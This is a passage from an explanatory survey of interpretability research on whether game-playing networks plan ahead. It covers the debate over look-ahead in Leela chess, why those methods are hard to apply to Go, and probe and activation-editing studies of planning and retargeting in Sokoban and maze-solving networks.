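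All these conditions concern the present board, but the pattern still requires information about h4, because the rook must be able to land there safely. Patching h4 would therefore disrupt the pattern, and a probe could find h4 in the activations. According to p.b., the methods can't distinguish the two explanations even in principle, because both require the same information and differ only in how the network computes it.

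*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024) tests whether Leela's value head gives a high chance of winning when its policy head finds a winning move. If Leela chooses a move because it has found a forced mate, its estimated chance of winning should be close to 100%. The test used composed chess problems, which differ from ordinary games and have solutions designed to be hard to guess. Of 193,704 problems, 1,895 with exactly one winning first move remained after checks with the chess engine Stockfish.

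Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the composed problems. Its average estimated chance of winning was only about 40% for the mates it solved, however long they were, and about 30% for those it missed. Even in problems it solved, the estimate fell towards zero when White had far fewer pieces. Leela also solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones, the reverse of what p.b. expected from a network that calculates. In the Lichess collection, it solved the shorter mates more often. As p.b. suggests, composers of short problems probably choose more surprising first moves, so length isn't a reliable measure of difficulty in either collection.

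Jenner replied that Leela probably found many of these first moves by luck, because they look natural even to a player who hasn't noticed why they win. His team had used the weak network to remove such cases. p.b. had considered a similar filter but thought critics could dismiss it as picking problems that such networks fail.

The value head's low estimates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because neither head uses the other's output. The network could represent a line that raises a move's policy score without affecting the value head's estimate. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, for example, the original value head rated White's and Black's chances as almost equal (a median difference of 0.02) at the positions that fine-tuning later corrected, although the policy head often ranked the winning move second. The low estimates are still evidence against the idea that the network routinely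 works out the whole mate and shares the result with both heads.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. p.b. concedes that the results also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. Jenner finds it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

### Patterns and algorithms on a spectrum

Jenner answers more generally that patterns and algorithms lie on a continuum. Suppose the training games include one case where a bishop drops back to h6 and blocks a rook's mate from h4. A network might learn only that exact case. It might also learn to handle rooks elsewhere on the h-file, then rooks on any file, then mates by a bishop, and eventually a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. Each step makes the learned rule more like a procedure for working out consequences, but no step clearly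 separates patterns from algorithms. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads operate in a wide range of positions.

According to p.b., even the broader rules are patterns. Look-ahead would let a network follow a forced line to a position it has never encountered and evaluate it, so p.b. proposed a test of generalisation. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. They would remove one tactical motif, such as mates on the back rank, from the examples for mate prediction but leave it in the examples for move prediction. The network would still learn the right moves. If it looks ahead, it could follow those moves and recognise the mate at the end. p.b. expects a network that relies on patterns to fail, because it would have no stored link between this motif and a forced mate.

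Jenner pointed out that a network might pass this test without look-ahead. If the two outputs share nearly all their layers, features learned for choosing moves will also help with mate prediction, which may then generalise to a narrow motif. He was much less sure what would happen with a broad motif such as all back-rank mates. Researchers could therefore remove increasingly broad motifs from the training data and record when mate prediction fails. They should remove only the positions several moves before mate and keep the finished mates, because otherwise a network that follows the line correctly might not recognise its end. A second network, trained only on mate prediction with the same positions removed, would show how well a network can do through ordinary generalisation.

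p.b. also suggested fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to get one king mated. This would be a retargeting test for chess. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a fresh network, but mostly by reusing something closer to patterns than to search, so a success would not settle the matter. Nor would a failure, given his doubt that Leela has a goal slot.

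### Limits on the transfer to Go

Leela's look-ahead in chess is compatible with Leela Zero's ladder heuristic in Go because the tasks differ. A ladder's outcome depends on a single stone along one line, whereas the outcome of the chess puzzles depends on which piece lands on which square and what it attacks from there. Nobody has run the chess experiments on comparable Go fights.

Attention made those experiments unusually easy because an attention head can move information from h4 to g6 in one step, and a single number controls how much passes. Leela Zero's convolutions have no such number for two distant points, so researchers would have to trace a signal through many channels and layers, as Du did for ladders. Convolution still allows look-ahead, but its reach is short, so a line that moves back and forth across the board takes up more of the network's fixed depth.

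For each square, Leela's input also includes a code for the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, which may help the network form the knight, bishop and rook heads. Go stones don't move once placed, and the effect of a new one depends on the strings and liberties around it, so a Go network would need a different mechanism to work out the consequences of a future stone.

The location of a future move is also harder to interpret in Go. In the corner position, the counterpart of h4 is A1, where Black makes the capture, but a heuristic would also record there that White's stones are short of liberties. After the opening convolution and one block, the activations at A1 depend on every stone within three points, including those at B2, C2 and C1. Patching A1 could therefore disturb the network's record of the present fight. Researchers would need to compare it with patches at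 neighbouring points and on boards where the same local stones lead to a different third move.

Suitable positions are also harder to find in Go. Lichess offers millions of chess puzzles with a single winning move and a short forced continuation. A Go position often has several acceptable moves, and the benefit of a good one may appear only after dozens more moves. Life-and-death problems and local captures are the closest equivalents, and a weak Go network could filter them as Little Demon 2 filtered the chess puzzles. Go networks with transformer blocks, such as the mixed network of Ju and colleagues, would be the best place to start, because researchers could zero their attention weights one at a time.

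## Recurrent networks that plan in Sokoban

Jenner's team did not show that editing a future move inside Leela makes the network choose a different move that researchers could predict from the edit. Researchers have shown this in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They have also worked out much of how one of these networks forms its plan, so it is a useful standard for judging the evidence from Go.

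### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push a box but never pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The usual research levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge. The median solution of a training level takes 30 steps.

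*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that later studies examine. Its activations form a grid that matches the board. The best-studied version has three layers of 3-by-3 convolutions with 32 channels each. It runs all three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run is called a tick. The activations carry over from one move to the next.

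The DRC learns by playing levels, without any planning program. It receives a reward for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. Training makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the network's value output predicted. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, the DRC isn't trained to match search results, so any planning in it must have developed because it increased reward.

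### Extra thinking steps

The early evidence came from behaviour alone. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 96% for a large residual network and 84% for a network with a built-in component for simulating the future. Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the unchanged board. The extra steps improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not benefit from them.

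More computation would also help a network without a plan if its heuristics needed several ticks to combine information from different parts of the board. The team had deliberately defined planning by behaviour, so the result met their definition but did not show that the network represented any future moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the DRC and looked at the levels it solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without those steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, so the extra time seems to prevent greedy pushes that block a later box. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether a plan was responsible.

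### Reading the plan

Taufeeque's team used nearly the same probe as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square, the probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off that square, or that no such push will happen. Correct predictions trace each box's route to a target.

Bush's basic probe uses only the 32 activations at one position in one layer. It scored far higher than a probe trained on the raw board, and adding the eight neighbouring positions hardly helped. The network therefore keeps its plan for each square at that square's position. However, the raw-board probe is linear, so it is easy to beat.

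Most squares are never part of a push, so both teams scored their probes with F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that are correct with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. Taufeeque's probe, which read all three layers, had an F1 of 86.4% on hard levels. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Bush and colleagues also tracked the plan as it formed. Over five thinking steps (15 ticks), the probe's predictions came steadily closer to what the agent later did. In their examples, routes grow outwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one.

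### Editing the plan

To test whether the network uses this plan, Taufeeque's team changed it. Let $h$ be the activations at a square and $p$ the probe's weights for "up", so that $p \cdot h$ is the probe's score for that direction. The smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

With $\alpha = 30$, which worked best for box directions, the edit raises an "up" score of 4 to 30. The team also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

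Across 24,000 test cases from hard levels, the box moved in the new direction 49.3% of the time. Many edits failed because the new direction would have jammed the box against a wall. The team therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The success rate on this more lenient measure was 82.5%.

Bush's team edited whole routes in levels built for the purpose, each with a short and a long route to the same end. They added the probe's "never" direction along the short route and the appropriate push direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the results for edits to the third layer, on 200 levels of each kind.

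| Route edited | Edit from trained probe | Random edit of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own walk | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In Taufeeque's test, however, edits to the agent's direction worked only 7.1% of the time. That test used ordinary hard levels, where the agent's path mostly follows from the plan for the boxes, and it changed only the square the agent was on. Bush's team changed several squares and repeated the edit at every step. The evidence for an internal plan that both predicts and controls later moves is therefore stronger for boxes than for the agent's path.

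### Pacing in place

The DRC sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward, so a well-trained network should avoid these cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of them on medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps.

The plan was worse than usual when a cycle began. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score was 51.1% at that point, compared with 68.1% at the same time step in episodes without a cycle. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the team replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

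They also retrained the network with the option of standing still at a lower penalty than moving. The lower this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still instead of pacing, while the total number of wasted steps stayed about the same. The network has evidently learned to delay when its plan is incomplete, although some cycles are probably accidents. This learned delay explains why forced thinking steps help. It is also better evidence of planning than the original test, because the plan's quality, the delay and the later moves all change together.

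### How a path grows

Probes show what a network represents, but not how it computes those representations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual channels and weights of the same DRC. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of planned routes, which the paper calls path channels. A channel for pushing right, for example, is active at the squares from which a box will be pushed right.

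Suppose a box stands in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 7. The box has to be pushed right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If $r_t(x)$ is the activation of a "push right" channel at column $x$ after step $t$, a simplified version of the computation is

$$r_{t+1}(x) = f\big(r_t(x) + w\,r_t(x-1) + w\,r_t(x+1) + e(x)\big)$$

where $w$ is a positive weight, $f$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, and $e(x)$ depends on the objects on the board.

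The plan then forms as follows:

1. **Starting points.** $e$ is positive at the box and just before the target, so columns 2 and 6 become active.
2. **Extension.** The term $w\,r_t(x-1)$ extends the route forward from the box to column 3, and $w\,r_t(x+1)$ extends it backward from the target to column 5. One step later the two halves meet at column 4.
3. **Stopping.** $e$ is negative at columns 1 and 7, which keeps the route from running past the box or the target.
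4. **Pruning.** A wall in column 4 would make the activation there negative, and the same weights would carry the negative value outwards and weaken the route on both sides.

The real network has several channels for each direction. It also has weights that pass activity from one direction to another, so that a route can turn. These weights are weaker, so the route goes straight where it can.

In one 20 by 20 level, the route growing back from the target went up, turned right and ran into a wall. The negative activation at the wall spread back along the route until another branch, near the start, became strong enough to replace that route. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route through the wall. They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. Making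 that activation positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for those that hold moves about to happen.

Two routes may also leave the same box in different directions. The channels for imminent moves inhibit one another at each square, so the stronger direction suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. Once one route remains, other channels pick out the agent's next step from it, and the network deletes each part of the route as the agent carries it out.

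To check that the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information these channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best result with a probe.

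The explanation also helped improve the network. On long zig-zag levels, the planned routes fade before they reach the target, and the network fails on grids larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 by 25. Four more networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and weights. The explanation is still incomplete, since 21 channels have no label and the team can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

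### Differences from textbook search

The DRC extends many partial routes over the present board at once, whereas a textbook search such as A* extends one at a time. The DRC handles some effects of time by keeping later moves in separate channels. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the second push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the first.

No one has found a separate score for each complete plan in the network either. The strength of a route's activations serves partly as a score, but it doesn't measure the reward the route would earn. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route, although every step reduces the reward. When the longer route needed three more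 squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Choosing the route that connects first works well because that is normally the shorter route.

The two studies by Taufeeque's team describe the network differently. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by comparing the values of several plans. They had found no values for individual plans, and the thinking time a level needed hardly depended on how many states A* had to examine. In 2025 they described a planning algorithm with backtracking and called the network a mesa-optimizer. The later evidence supports internal search in a loose sense, because the network holds competing partial routes at the same time and selects among them. It does not show search by the 2024 definition, which requires choosing the plan with the highest predicted value, because the network selects square by square, largely by which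 route connects first.

This is still more than the diagonal signal that might explain Leela Zero's ladder judgements. Both could spread across the board by convolution, but a path channel specifies a push the agent will make later, and changing the channel changes that push.

### Changing the route and changing the goal

All the edits described so far change how a box travels but leave the network's goal of putting boxes on targets unchanged. When the 2024 team stopped editing, the network usually replaced the imposed plan with a better one. The team also trained a probe for the target that the agent would fill next, but editing that representation changed the agent's action as intended in only 4.6% of cases.

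Target squares start the backward routes and stop the forward ones, which suggests that the goal is built into the weights that respond to targets. Adding a false target to the activations might send a box to an empty square, but the network would still be planning to fill a square it represents as a target. To retarget it towards failure, researchers would have to make it choose moves that make the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box into a corner, and no part of the mechanism appears to be a switch for that.

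A network that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese comes closer to having a replaceable destination. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) identified 11 channels that track the cheese. They could make the network head for a square of their choice by editing these channels. They measured success by the normalised probability that the network follows the path from the start to that square. This probability averaged 0.647 over all the open squares of 13 by 13 mazes when they edited a single channel, and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

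Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it. The edited channels are best understood as a record of where the cheese is. Changing them gives the rest of the network false information about the maze, much as Du's patch to channel 118 made Leela Zero respond to a ladder breaker that wasn't there. The mouse goes somewhere else, but the network's aim of reaching the cheese may be unchanged, so the channels hold a destination rather than an objective in general.

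The maze result also doesn't show that the network plans. It might work out a route in advance, or it might choose at each junction the corridor that seems to lead towards the marked square. So a network can be easy to redirect without evidence that it plans, while the Sokoban network has a well-documented plan and no known goal slot. Together, the two cases make ease of retargeting weaker evidence for or against planning.

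### Counterparts in Go

The Sokoban network most like a Go network is a nine-block residual network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for comparison. It has no memory between moves. A probe that read all its blocks predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, almost as high as for the DRC, and was about 80% accurate 50 steps ahead. Probes that read a single block scored at most 63.9%, in the early middle of the network, so different blocks probably hold different parts of the plan. A single pass through a fixed stack of convolutions can evidently produce a readable long-term plan. However, the team reported only probe scores for this network, without the edits that showed the DRC uses its plan.

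| Finding in Sokoban or the maze | Nearest counterpart in Go |
|---|---|
| Extra internal steps improve play | None for an AlphaGo Zero-style network, whose number of layers is fixed; outside search adds whole passes instead |
| Probes read moves far ahead | Probes for Go concepts and a feature that marks dead groups; the probe for the move two turns ahead is a proposal |
| Editing a planned move changes the later move | None known; Du's patch changes the record of a present stone |
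| Channels hold future moves and affect play | Du's channels that seem to play out a ladder, with no causal role found |
| Weights extend a route step by step | A possible diagonal signal for ladders, whose mechanism is only partly known |
| Negative activations prune a failed route | None known |
| Editing activations changes the destination | None known; switching a local goal, such as which string to capture, is a proposal |

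Sokoban is also easier to study than Go. A box's route can be drawn on the board with one direction per square. A Go plan may have to branch on the opponent's replies, and a simple map of future stones could miss those branches. Researchers could first test whether editing the Sokoban residual network's plan within a single pass changes the next push. If it does, the same method would be worth trying on a Go network without memory, and a failure there would be less likely to be due to the method itself.
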